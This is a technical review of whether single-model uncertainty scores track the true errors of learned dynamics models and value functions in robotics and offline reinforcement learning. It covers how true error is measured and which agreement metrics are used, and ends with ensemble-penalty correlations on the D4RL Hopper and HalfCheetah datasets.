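# Do single-model uncertainty scores track the true errors of learned dynamics models and value functions?

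## Uncertainty scores and the errors they are meant to predict

A robot that plans ahead needs to predict what its actions will do. It often uses a dynamics model, which is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The function is usually a neural network fitted to recorded experience. No such model is right everywhere. An uncertainty score is a number, computed for a state or for a state and action, that should be high where the model is likely to be wrong, so that the robot can stop, ask for help or do something else before acting on a bad prediction. Experiments have to test whether a given score is high in those places, which is a separate question from whether robots that use the score do better.

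Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, applied the idea to the game of Jenga. A Franka robot arm with two cameras had to pull a block out of a tower without bringing it down, then lay the block on top. The training data held 720 recordings: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random motions that touched nothing. Because a tower can fall in many more ways than 90 recordings cover, the system treated any predicted transition whose uncertainty score passed a threshold as a failure, just like a collapsed tower. It overrode the human operator when a command led towards either kind of failure. A toy example in the same paper shows why this seemed necessary. A learned model of a small car, with no data from inside a forbidden region, predicted that a car driven into the region would jump out to a safe spot.

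In a simpler simulated task, pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, the controller failed in 41% of 1,000 runs with no filter, 30% with a filter that lacked the uncertainty score, and 20% with a filter that used it. The lower failure rate is only indirect evidence that the score tracks the model's errors. Adding the score to the filter also reduced the model's average loss per run from 60.2 to 43.1. This fits the idea that the score keeps the arm in situations the model predicts well, but an average over runs can't show whether the score was high for the particular predictions that were wrong. Seo and colleagues set the score's threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to limit how often the filter flags familiar transitions. This method doesn't limit how many wrong predictions score below the threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that the model can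 still predict a familiar transition badly.

### States, policies and values

A state is the description of the system that the model uses, such as joint angles and velocities, or a compressed code for a camera image. An action is what the controller can set, such as a motor torque. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A value function predicts the total reward an agent will collect from a state under a given policy, usually with less weight on later rewards.

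If f is the true dynamics and f̂ the learned model, the dynamics error at a state s and action a is the distance between the true and predicted next states, ‖f(s, a) − f̂(s, a)‖. The value error is the difference between the predicted and the actual expected future reward.

Both errors matter most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions with no new interaction. An agent that can still interact will try an action it has overrated, get a poor reward and correct itself. An offline agent can't do this, and its policy search tends to favor actions that look rewarding because the model is wrong about them. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in robot safety filters trained offline, where actions with little data behind them produce invented transitions that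 the policy then exploits. A common remedy is to subtract a multiple of an uncertainty score U from the predicted reward r̂, so that the policy trains on r̂(s, a) − λU(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) uses this form, with U as a substitute for the model's actual error, which would be the preferred penalty but can't be computed without the true dynamics.

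### Epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and error

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Under the working definition in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), it is high for an input unlike any seen before and falls once that input is added to the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the world, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

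Error is something else again. It is a fact about one prediction. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, write out how it relates to noise for a model that predicts a single number. Suppose the true outcome at input x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the model predicts f̂(x). Then

expected squared error = σ²(x) + (f̂(x) − μ(x))².

Suppose a puck pushed the same way each time stops at points scattered around an average position with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the model predicts a point 1 cm from that average. The expected squared error is 5 cm², of which 4 cm² comes from the scatter and 1 cm² from the model's error in predicting the average. More data can reduce only the model's part. In a system without noise, the model's part is the whole error.

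Lahlou and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as that squared miss (in general, the loss beyond what noise makes unavoidable). Under their definition, an ideal epistemic score would match the model's error by construction. Most scores in use are not built that way, though they are also called epistemic. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the literature has used "epistemic" for different quantities, based on density, information and variance. They also show that, under squared loss, variance is exactly the loss a forecaster should expect if the forecaster's own beliefs are correct. The variance is calculated without checking those beliefs against the world, so a model can report a small variance and be badly wrong. A model can also be right by luck at a point where it has no nearby data.

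A robot can measure its model's prediction error once it reaches the next state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses this error in a safety filter, which compares the state the model predicted with the state inferred from the current camera image and becomes more cautious when the two diverge. This check comes one step late and covers only the actions the robot took, so the robot needs an uncertainty score to judge an action before taking it.

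### Four scores from a single model, and the ensemble they compete with

In the formulas below, x stands for a state and action together and xᵢ for a recorded pair in the training data.

**Mean distance to the k nearest data points.** Take the k recorded pairs closest to x under some distance d and average:

U(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, xᵢ).

If the three nearest pairs lie at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the score for k = 3 is 0.4. The score needs no training, but someone has to choose d. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses k = 10 and straight-line distance, rescaling the state variables but leaving the actions in their raw units, arguing that the size of a motor command has physical meaning. Wanjari starts from the hypothesis that epistemic uncertainty is proportional to this distance. The paper tests policies trained with the penalty but does not measure the error. Straight-line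 distance is nearly useless for camera images, since two pictures of the same scene can differ in every pixel.

**Negative log-density.** Fit a probability density q to the recorded pairs and score x by

U(x) = −log q(x),

which is large where recorded data are rare. The density can be a mixture of Gaussians or a more flexible network. One choice connects density directly to distance. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, put a small Gaussian of width σ on every data point and average them. They prove that the negative log of this density, multiplied by σ², equals a smoothed version of the squared distance to the data, plus a constant that does not depend on x. As σ shrinks, the smoothed distance turns into half the squared distance to the nearest point. Density and distance therefore rank inputs identically in this case, and it is only with other density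 models, or with more smoothing, that the two become different tests.

**A network's predicted variance.** Here the network outputs a mean m(x) and a variance v(x) for the next state, and the score is v(x). For a one-dimensional state, training minimises the average of

½ log v(x) + (s′ − m(x))² / 2v(x)

over recorded transitions, where s′ is the next state that occurred. For a fixed m, the v that minimises this at a given input is the average squared miss at that input. So on the training data v estimates the noise plus whatever the network failed to fit, and since a large network fits its training data closely, what remains is mostly noise. Away from the data the loss does not constrain v at all. Tennenholtz and Mannor make a related complaint about their own network's variance output, that it does not separate noise in the environment from missing data.

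**Gaussian-process posterior variance.** A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts by similarity. A kernel k(x, x′) states how strongly the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other, and the prediction at x combines the recorded outcomes accordingly. The variance left over at x is

U(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x),

where X is the set of recorded inputs and σ² the noise variance. With a single noiseless data point at distance r, and the standard kernel exp(−r²/2ℓ²), this reduces to 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²). It is 0 at the data point, about 0.63 at one length scale ℓ and 0.98 at two. After that it hardly moves, so it cannot rank one distant input above another. Recorded outcomes appear nowhere in the formula, except through the choice of kernel settings.

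Exact Gaussian process inference takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so large applications approximate it, and the choice of approximation affects the uncertainty. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared the uncertainty of two approximations in a gap between the training data, which stayed empty as the training set grew from a thousand points to a million. One approximation summarises the data by a few representative points, and its uncertainty in the gap stayed high. The other replaces the kernel with a fixed number of random features, and at a million points its uncertainty in the gap had shrunk to the level it had where there was data.

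**Ensemble disagreement** is the standard of comparison. It needs several networks, trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. The simplest version is the spread of their K mean predictions around the average prediction m̄:

U(x) = (1/K) Σ ‖mₖ(x) − m̄(x)‖².

The networks should agree where data constrain their predictions and disagree elsewhere. The Jenga system used a refined score, the entropy (breadth) of the networks' pooled forecast minus the average entropy of their individual forecasts. This score is zero when all the networks predict the same spread of outcomes, however broad, so noise alone does not raise it. An ensemble requires training and running K networks, which is the main practical argument for scores that need only one. Low disagreement does not guarantee low error, since networks of the same design can all be wrong in the same way. In a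 one-dimensional comparison by Suh and colleagues, the ensemble, the Gaussian process and the distance score all underestimated the true error to some degree.

### Feature collapse

When states are images, a natural choice is to measure distance or density on the features inside a trained network, where similar scenes should lie close together. This can fail through feature collapse, in which the network maps distant inputs to nearly the same features. An unfamiliar input can then have nearly the same features as familiar ones, so its measured distance to the data is small.

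Training can cause a network's features to crowd together. Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on a network's features, and found that the training objective contains a term that shrinks as this happens. In their two-dimensional illustration, an unconstrained network mapped the plane onto a single line, which put a point far from both classes among the training data. They also tested whether the uncertainty score could distinguish photographs of house numbers from the object photographs in the training set. They measured the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One published method scored 0.498 without a constraint on its features and 0.959 with one, though the constrained version also used a different network architecture, which may explain part of the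 difference. The unconstrained network still classified 93.6% of familiar images correctly, so accurate predictions do not show that the distances between features are meaningful.

The constraint requires the distance between any two inputs' features to be at least K₁ times and at most K₂ times the distance between the inputs. The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Researchers approximate the constraint either by penalizing the network's gradients, as in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), or by limiting how far each layer can stretch its input. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) observes that the constraint preserves a particular distance between inputs, typically the straight-line one, and that a suitable distance for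 high-dimensional inputs is hard to choose. Researchers moved to features to avoid this difficulty, so the constraint largely reintroduces it.

A dynamics model can predict an ordinary-looking next state from an unusual state and action, as with the car that jumped to safety. Seo and colleagues tested this on the toy car by training safety filters with different scores. A filter that used the density of the state code alone recognised 56% of the truly unsafe states. One that used the density of the state code and action together recognised 87%, and one that used ensemble disagreement recognised 95%. These percentages measure the filters' performance rather than dynamics error, but they are a good reason to score the input to a prediction rather than its output.

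### Why distance should have anything to do with error

The best argument for a link needs only one assumption: the model's error cannot change too fast. Suppose the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. Start at a recorded pair xᵢ, where the error e(xᵢ) can be checked against the recorded outcome, and move to a new pair x. On the way the error can grow by at most L times the distance travelled. So

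e(x) ≤ e(xᵢ) + L · ‖x − xᵢ‖.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) derive this upper bound for dynamics models in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*. In their one-dimensional example, the error changes by at most 0.192 per unit of distance, no point in the region is further than 0.363 from the data, and the largest training error is 0.116. The error anywhere in the region is therefore at most 0.192 × 0.363 + 0.116, or about 0.186. Each recorded pair gives a valid bound, so one can use the tightest, as *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) does. A slightly more distant pair may give a tighter bound than the nearest one if its training error is smaller.

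Real errors can be close to the ceiling or far below it. Knuth and colleagues planned paths that stayed near the training data, and at each step their controller chose the action that the learned model predicted would return the system to the plan. Any remaining gap between the system and the plan is therefore the model's error on that step. In a two-dimensional system, the ceiling was 0.215 and the largest gap was 0.199. On a simulated quadrotor, the ceiling was 0.134 and the largest gap per flight averaged 0.003. When the planner ignored where the training data lay, the quadrotor's largest gap per flight averaged 10.6, so leaving the data did coincide with large errors in that system.

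The weak point is L, because nobody knows its value for a real robot. Suh and colleagues say it is difficult to obtain without structural knowledge of the system. Knuth and colleagues estimate it from the steepest slopes between pairs of sampled points, assuming that the true dynamics contain no noise. With noise, the same input can produce two different outcomes, which makes the estimated slope infinite. The estimate also holds only inside the sampled region, and L may be larger outside it, where the ceiling would be most useful. Contact probably also causes trouble, since a foot that just clears a step and one that just catches it have very different next states.

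Wanjari gives the corresponding upper bound for value functions. The error of the learned value is at most its error on the data plus the distance times the sum of two constants, one for the learned function and one for the true one. The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are harder to accept. Wanjari justifies both constants by the structure of neural networks, but the true value function is not a neural network. Wanjari also assumes that the learned values are accurate on the data because the network was trained on them, but the data contain rewards and next states, not true values.

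Even where L is known, a rising ceiling does not imply that error rises with distance. For example, five points at distances 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the data could have errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The error changes by 1 per unit of distance, so L = 1, and the ceiling rises from 0.5 to 0.9. No error exceeds the ceiling, yet the correlation between distance and error is −1. This could plausibly happen with a walking robot if its recordings come mostly from moments of ground contact, which are hard to predict, and the unfamiliar states are ones where it is in the air and falling freely, which is easier.

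The same assumption gives a lower bound, e(xᵢ) − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖, so the true error lies in a range around the training error that widens with distance from xᵢ. The error must be small close to a recorded pair that the model fits well, but far from the data it can be anywhere from zero to the upper bound.

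## How true error is obtained and compared with a score

Testing an uncertainty score requires both the score and the dynamics error at the same state and action, for many transitions. The error is harder to compute than the score because it requires the next state that the true system would have reached. Researchers get that state from a simulator, from recorded transitions held out of training, or from recordings of a different policy. Value error is even harder to compute, because a true value is a sum of rewards over a whole future.

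### Replay, held-out recordings and transfer

A physics simulator can start from any chosen state, and Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) used this to measure a learned dynamics model's true error in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their data came from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, and covered two simulated robots, Hopper (a single hopping leg) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner). They trained a dynamics model on a dataset, then trained policies entirely inside the model, with no penalty for uncertainty. They kept the five policies whose predicted total reward most exceeded the reward they actually earned. They ran these policies inside the model to generate rollouts (sequences of predicted steps) and computed an uncertainty score at every step. They then loaded each state and action into MuJoCo, the physics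 simulator that D4RL's robots run in, and recorded the next state it computed. The error was the mean squared difference between that state and the model's prediction.

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024) used a similar procedure in *SUMO*. They drew 100 starting states from each dataset and ran a policy for 100 steps from each state, which gave 10,000 transitions per dataset. They chose long rollouts because a model's mistakes compound, so later steps are more likely to contain bad predictions.

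Replay has the advantage of testing a score in the states a policy reaches by exploiting the model's mistakes, which is where an offline agent goes wrong. But the simulator restarts from the model's own state at every step, so the error covers only that step and excludes earlier drift. The result also depends on which policies generate the rollouts. Both teams trained theirs without the penalty a working agent would have, so the rollouts probably reach stranger states than such an agent would visit. Finally, replay needs a simulator, because nobody can put a physical robot into an exact mid-stride state with every joint velocity right.

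Held-out recordings avoid that problem, since the true next state is already in the file. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) retested a published dynamics model of a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D, on ten 20-second recordings with 50 measurements per second. Singh also trained new models in five rounds, leaving out two recordings each time, so each recording was held out once. Leaving out whole recordings matters because, with measurements 20 milliseconds apart, a single held-out row would have near-copies in the training set. For the same reason, test trajectories that overlap in time are not independent evidence.

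A held-out test covers only states that the recording policy visited, so it can show that a score identifies the harder moments of familiar behavior, but not that the score rises when a new policy goes elsewhere. Mistakes in the data or code can also distort the measured error. Singh found that the ten recordings in the published data were joined end to end without marking the joins, so 352 of the 9,961 windows cut from the file ran from the end of one recording into the start of the next. At each join, the "true next state" is a reset rather than a result of the physics. The published evaluation code also paired each state with the action from one step earlier, which raised the one-step error by 55%.

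It can be unclear whether a recording was held out from training. No file lists the rows used to train the published model. Its one-step error was 0.083 on eight of the recordings and 0.085 on the other two, whereas a model that Singh trained on those eight had an error of 0.075 on them and 0.12 on the other two. The published model's similar errors on the two groups are consistent with training on all ten recordings, some of them or none.

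The third option is transfer, which Lu and colleagues used when they trained a model on one D4RL dataset and tested it on others for the same robot. The datasets come from policies that range from random actions to expert running. Every test state is physically possible and comes with its recorded next state, so the method would also work for physical robots with recordings from several controllers. How much the test states differ from the training data varies a lot between pairs of datasets. Random motion includes almost nothing like expert running, while the "medium-expert" dataset mixes equal amounts of medium and expert data, so about half of it should resemble the training data of a model trained on "medium".

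No policy in the other datasets was trained to exploit this model, so transfer can miss errors that appear when a policy does exploit it. On HalfCheetah, every score Lu and colleagues tried agreed less well with the error in replay than in transfer. On Hopper, the scores that worked well in transfer worked about as well in replay.

### Missing variables, impossible states and units

A simulator needs the complete physical state, but a recording usually stores only what the policy observed. D4RL's recordings leave out a displacement value that MuJoCo requires. Lu and colleagues set it to zero and found that this did not affect the dynamics. That makes sense if the value is only how far the robot has travelled over flat ground, since that distance, unlike a velocity, does not affect how the robot moves next.

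*MOPO* (2020), which introduced an offline algorithm that subtracts a predicted-variance penalty from the reward, tested how much better the algorithm would do if the penalty were the model's true error. The test covered only two of the paper's four datasets because the true error could not be obtained from the simulator for the other two, which were recordings of a two-legged walker and a task in which a four-legged "ant" has to run at an angle. Later papers did report errors for both tasks, *COMBO* (2021) for the ant and Qiao and colleagues for a newer release of the walker data, so the obstacle seems to be practical rather than fundamental. Anyone who fills in a missing variable can check the guess by first replaying recorded transitions. If the simulator doesn't return the recorded next state, the same discrepancy will distort every error measured on the model's rollouts.

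A second problem is that a state fifty steps into a rollout is generated by the model and may be physically impossible, with a foot below the floor, for example. Lu and colleagues found that MuJoCo accepted almost any combination of state and action unless the numbers were abnormally large, so they clipped states to the range from −10 to 10. Clipping changes the state, so unless the score is recomputed, the score and the error belong to different inputs. Even without clipping, it is unclear what a correct prediction from an impossible state would be. A high score seems desirable for such a state whatever the simulator returns, but the replay test counts it as a mistake if the measured error is small.

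For this reason Lu and colleagues also measured the distance from each state and action to the nearest recorded pair, as a separate check on whether the input was unfamiliar. Qiao and colleagues took the opposite course. They argue that it is difficult to decide whether a transition is truly out of distribution, and treat a large dynamics error as the sign that it is. Under their definition, an unfamiliar transition that the model predicts well is not out of distribution. (Their score also includes the predicted next state, which enters the error too.)

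The measured error also depends on the units of the state variables. Suppose a model misses a joint angle by 0.05 radians and a joint velocity by 1 radian per second. The straight-line error is √(0.05² + 1²), or about 1.001, so the angle contributes almost nothing, although a miss of 0.05 radians might be enough to make a robot hit a step instead of clearing it. Singh puts the state variables on a common scale before adding up their errors. The choice of scale matters too, because dividing by a variable's usual spread gives great weight to small misses in a variable that hardly moved during training.

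### Measures of agreement

If five transitions have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and errors of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, the score ranks them correctly by error, but its values are far smaller than the errors.

Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) replaces each score and each error by its position in the sorted list and correlates the positions. With n transitions and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

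where dᵢ is the difference between the two positions of transition i. Here every difference is zero and ρ = 1. Linear correlation (Pearson's r) uses the values themselves:

r = Σ (uᵢ − ū)(eᵢ − ē) / √(Σ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σ (eᵢ − ē)²),

where uᵢ are the scores, eᵢ the errors, and ū and ē their averages. In the example r = 20.6 / √(0.1 × 7422.8), or about 0.76. It falls short of 1 because the last error is far above any line through the others.

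Two other measures test how well the score detects large errors, and both require an error cutoff that separates bad transitions from ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues label a transition bad if its error exceeds the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile. The ROC curve plots the share of bad transitions with a score above a threshold against the share of ordinary ones, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random bad transition has a higher score than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that ordinary transitions tend to have higher scores than bad ones.

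To calculate average precision, we rank the transitions from highest score to lowest. At each bad transition, we take the share of the list so far that is bad, then average these shares. If the list runs bad, ordinary, bad, and there are no other bad transitions, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A random score has an average precision of roughly the share of bad transitions in the data, so the baseline is 0.05 when the cutoff is the 95th percentile.

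The ROC curve and precision can give very different impressions of a score when bad transitions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transitions are bad, and a threshold catches 9 of them while also flagging 50 of the 990 ordinary ones. This is a good point on the ROC curve, since the threshold catches 90% of bad transitions and flags only about 5% of ordinary ones. But precision is only about 15%, because just 9 of the 59 flagged transitions are bad.

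Coverage and the error-to-spread ratio check whether the score has the right size. They apply only to scores meant as a standard deviation σ in the units of the state. A predicted variance, a Gaussian-process variance or an ensemble's spread can supply such a σ, but a negative log-density cannot, and a distance to the data must first be converted. Singh measures coverage by counting how often the absolute error is within one or two σ, for each state variable separately. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution with the predicted σ, the shares should be 68% and 95%. The error-to-spread ratio is the mean absolute error divided by the mean σ, and should be √(2/π), about 0.80, because that is the mean absolute value of a Gaussian error with σ = 1.

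Counting errors of 10 or more as bad, the five transitions give:

| Measure | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Does a higher score go with a higher error? | 1 |
| Linear correlation | Does error rise along a straight line with the score? | 0.76 |
| Area under the ROC curve | How often does a bad transition have a higher score than an ordinary one? | 1 |
| Average precision | What share of alarms are real, averaged over thresholds? | 1 |
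| One-sigma coverage | What share of errors is no larger than the score? | 0% |
| Error-to-spread ratio | How large are errors relative to the score? | 77 |

*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) warns of this case, in which scores are always far too low but still have a high rank correlation with the true errors. Multiplying the scores by 11 would raise one-sigma coverage to 60%, close to the target. Two-sigma coverage would also be 60%, against a target of 95%, because the last two errors would still be more than twice their rescaled scores.

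The right measure of agreement depends on how the score is used. A stopping rule compares the score with a threshold, so only the order of the scores matters, provided someone can set the threshold from data. A reward penalty λU requires more, because the constant λ can correct a wrong scale but not an error that grows much faster than the score. In that case, the penalty will be too small where the model is worst. *COMBO* tested this stricter requirement by rescaling predicted variance and true model error to run from 0 to 1 and fitting a straight line between them.

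A higher linear correlation doesn't always mean that a score ranks errors better. Taking the logarithm of the five errors raises r from 0.76 to 0.95 without changing their order. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) found that, for image classifiers, one uncertainty measure had a higher linear correlation with errors than another (0.497 against 0.353) but ranked the errors less well. Lu and colleagues report both linear and rank correlation but rely more on rank correlation, because outliers and the shape of a score's distribution affect it less. They use linear correlation mainly to see how that shape changes.

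A useless score can still have good coverage. A model that reports the same σ everywhere can reach exactly 68% coverage, but a constant σ can't show where the errors are larger. Miscalibration at low σ can also cancel miscalibration at high σ. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, simulated errors that were 25% too large where σ was low and 20% too small where it was high, and a standard measure of overall calibration was still close to perfect. To address this, they sort the predictions by σ, divide them into groups and compare the predicted and observed error in each group. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) reduces the comparison to one number. For each of 15 equal groups, it takes the gap between the mean predicted variance and the mean squared error, divides it by the mean predicted variance, and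 then averages the results.

Another measure is closer to what a stopping rule does. The researcher discards the transitions with the highest scores, a few at a time, and computes the average error of the rest after each removal. In the example, the average falls from 23.2 to 4 after one removal. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for the area between this error curve and the one obtained by discarding the largest errors first, and recommends it over rank correlation. Both the area and rank correlation depend only on the order of the scores, so neither can detect a wrong scale.

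### One noisy outcome per score

In a noisy system, the recorded next state is one of many that could have occurred, so the measured error includes noise as well as the model's own miss. For the puck with 2 cm of scatter and a 1 cm miss, the expected squared error was 5 cm². For a push on a smoother surface, where the scatter is only 0.5 cm but the model misses the average by 2 cm, it is 4.25 cm². A score that perfectly tracks the model's own miss is higher for the second push, but the recorded squared error is on average higher for the first, so the test would penalize a correct score.

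Lu and colleagues justify squared error as ground truth only for deterministic systems. The theory behind reward penalties is based on a distance between the true and predicted distributions of next states. If each distribution puts all its probability on a single state, this reduces to the distance between those two states, which a replay test can measure. The argument holds for MuJoCo, whose dynamics are deterministic. In a noisy simulator, one could replay the same state and action many times and average the outcomes, but a recording of a physical robot contains only one outcome for each action taken.

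Noise also limits how high a correlation can go. Rasmussen and colleagues drew one random error from each of many known values of σ and used those same values as the scores, so the scores were correct by construction. The rank correlation between scores and errors was only 0.55. It fell to 0.31 when they restricted σ to between 0.5 and 1.5, a range they consider realistic for chemical data, and rose to 0.99 when they averaged 100 errors for each σ. A single error is weak evidence of the σ it came from, so when two inputs have nearly equal σ, the one with the larger σ is only slightly more likely to have the larger error. A score could reach a correlation of 1 with single draws only if it predicted each error in advance, which *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) calls an unlikely oracle.

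Without a reference value, researchers have interpreted similar rank correlations in opposite ways. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one group that took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence of a useful score and another that took 0.52 as a reason not to rely on the ranking. They propose comparing the observed correlation with an expected one, calculated by drawing artificial errors from the predicted σ values, computing the rank correlation, and averaging over about 1,000 repetitions. For nine models that predicted a property of molecules, the observed correlations were 0.10 to 0.14 and the expected ones 0.18 to 0.21. The scores did fall short, but the reference value was about 0.2 rather than 1.

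The method needs a score that is a standard deviation, so it does not directly help with distances or densities. The excuse for ordering errors incorrectly is also weaker in a deterministic simulator, because the error at a given state and action is a fixed number and a score could in principle order such errors correctly.

### Correlations pooled over datasets and time steps

Most replay tests put all the steps of all the rollouts into one list before computing a correlation, which can make a score look better than it is. Suppose a test measures four transitions early in a rollout and four late in it:

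| | Scores | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| Late | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 12, 14, 11, 13 |

The rank correlation is exactly 0 among both the early transitions and the late ones, but 0.76 across all eight. The score separates the late steps, which have larger errors, from the early ones, but it does not rank the errors within either group. A counter that records only "early" or "late" would do better, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

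The trend in this example is common in real tests. Lu and colleagues computed the median error at each step over 30,000 rollouts per dataset and found that it rose with the step number in every case but one. In individual rollouts, however, errors came in spikes and the model often recovered afterwards, so the step number alone would miss much of what a good score should detect. Singh therefore uses the step number as a baseline that any score has to beat. Another way to remove the trend would be to compute the correlation separately at each step and then average the results.

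Pooling datasets has the same effect if one dataset is harder than another and also has higher scores throughout. Lu and colleagues average the correlations from separate datasets, and Qiao and colleagues list each dataset's correlation separately, so neither result has this problem. However, both pool the steps within each dataset.

A pooled correlation is still the relevant one for some purposes. If a single threshold decides when to cut off a rollout, a score that rises with the step number will trigger the cutoff at roughly the right time. But such a score doesn't help a robot choose between two actions in its current state, because both actions have the same step number.

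## Ensemble penalties tested by replay in a simulator

Papers on offline reinforcement learning often assume that uncertainty scores track error. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), for example, states that prediction error on unfamiliar inputs is typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. Lu and colleagues measured how well six scores, all computed from the same ensemble, correlated with the true error. On recordings from other policies, the best score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 for both robots they tested, Hopper and HalfCheetah. On rollouts by policies that exploited the model's mistakes, it was 0.79 for Hopper and 0.61 for HalfCheetah.

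Their paper came out in 2021 and appeared at ICLR in 2022. Later studies have copied parts of its method. Qiao and colleagues cite it for their use of rank and linear correlation. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) adopts its comparison of scores within a single offline algorithm.

### The D4RL datasets

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) published *D4RL*, a set of offline learning tasks, each with a fixed training dataset (typically a million steps) and a simulator for testing the finished policy. They chose simulators because a new policy may take actions that nobody recorded, so recordings alone can't show how well it would do. Testing every policy on a physical system would be hard to standardize, and they considered estimates of a policy's reward from old recordings too unreliable. In a 2017 competition on placing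 advertisements, those estimates varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable, despite a very large dataset.

D4RL's tasks include mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand, but Lu and colleagues measured correlations only on Hopper and HalfCheetah. D4RL has several datasets for each of these robots. The "random" data come from a policy with random initial weights. For "medium", Fu and colleagues stopped a policy's training partway and recorded a million steps of its behavior. "Medium-replay", which some papers call "mixed", contains every step recorded during training up to the medium level, so it covers a wide range of skill. D4RL also has expert and medium-expert datasets.

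Fu and colleagues included these robots for consistency with earlier work. They designed other tasks to resemble practical data, using human demonstrations and hand-written controllers, and found that most algorithms performed poorly on them. The correlations below therefore come from the part of the benchmark least like practical data. The data are still available through *Minari* (2026), a public library of reinforcement learning datasets with 31 datasets in its D4RL collection. Minari also publishes the scripts that generated them, so a researcher could make a new dataset with a different policy and repeat the tests.

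### Six penalties from one ensemble

Lu and colleagues call the six scores penalties, because offline algorithms subtract them from the predicted reward. Each network in the ensemble predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The penalties combine these outputs in different ways:

- Maximum predicted variance is the largest spread that any one network predicts. *MOPO* (2020) introduced it as a reward penalty.
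- Maximum pairwise difference is the largest distance between two networks' mean predictions, maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖.
- Ensemble variance is (1/N) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄², where N is the number of networks and μ̄ the average of their means. It equals the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means.
- Ensemble standard deviation is the square root of ensemble variance.
- Log-likelihood variance takes a next state sampled from one network, computes its log-likelihood under every network, and measures how much these values vary.
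- Leave-one-out divergence picks a network at random and measures how far its Gaussian is from a single Gaussian that summarizes the others.

Suppose three networks predict that a joint will be at positions 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The largest predicted standard deviation is 0.2, and the largest pairwise difference between the predicted positions is 0.4. The average predicted variance is 0.02 and the variance of the means is about 0.027. Their sum is the ensemble variance, about 0.047, so the ensemble standard deviation is about 0.22.

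Maximum predicted variance is the closest of the six penalties to a single-model score. It takes the largest variance predicted by any member of the ensemble and ignores disagreement between members. Lu and colleagues label it "aleatoric", but MuJoCo has no noise, so the variance a network learns there reflects what it failed to fit. The penalty therefore has some chance of tracking error, at least near the training data.

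### Correlation with the true error

Lu and colleagues computed all six penalties in transfer between datasets and again in replay, where they used rollouts by the five policies that most exploited the model. Those policies could all have found the same flaw in the model, so the researchers trained policies from four random seeds. A two-dimensional projection for one Hopper dataset showed that the rollouts were about as varied as the training data and fell partly outside it.

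The table gives rank correlations with the true squared error, averaged over datasets.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
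| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

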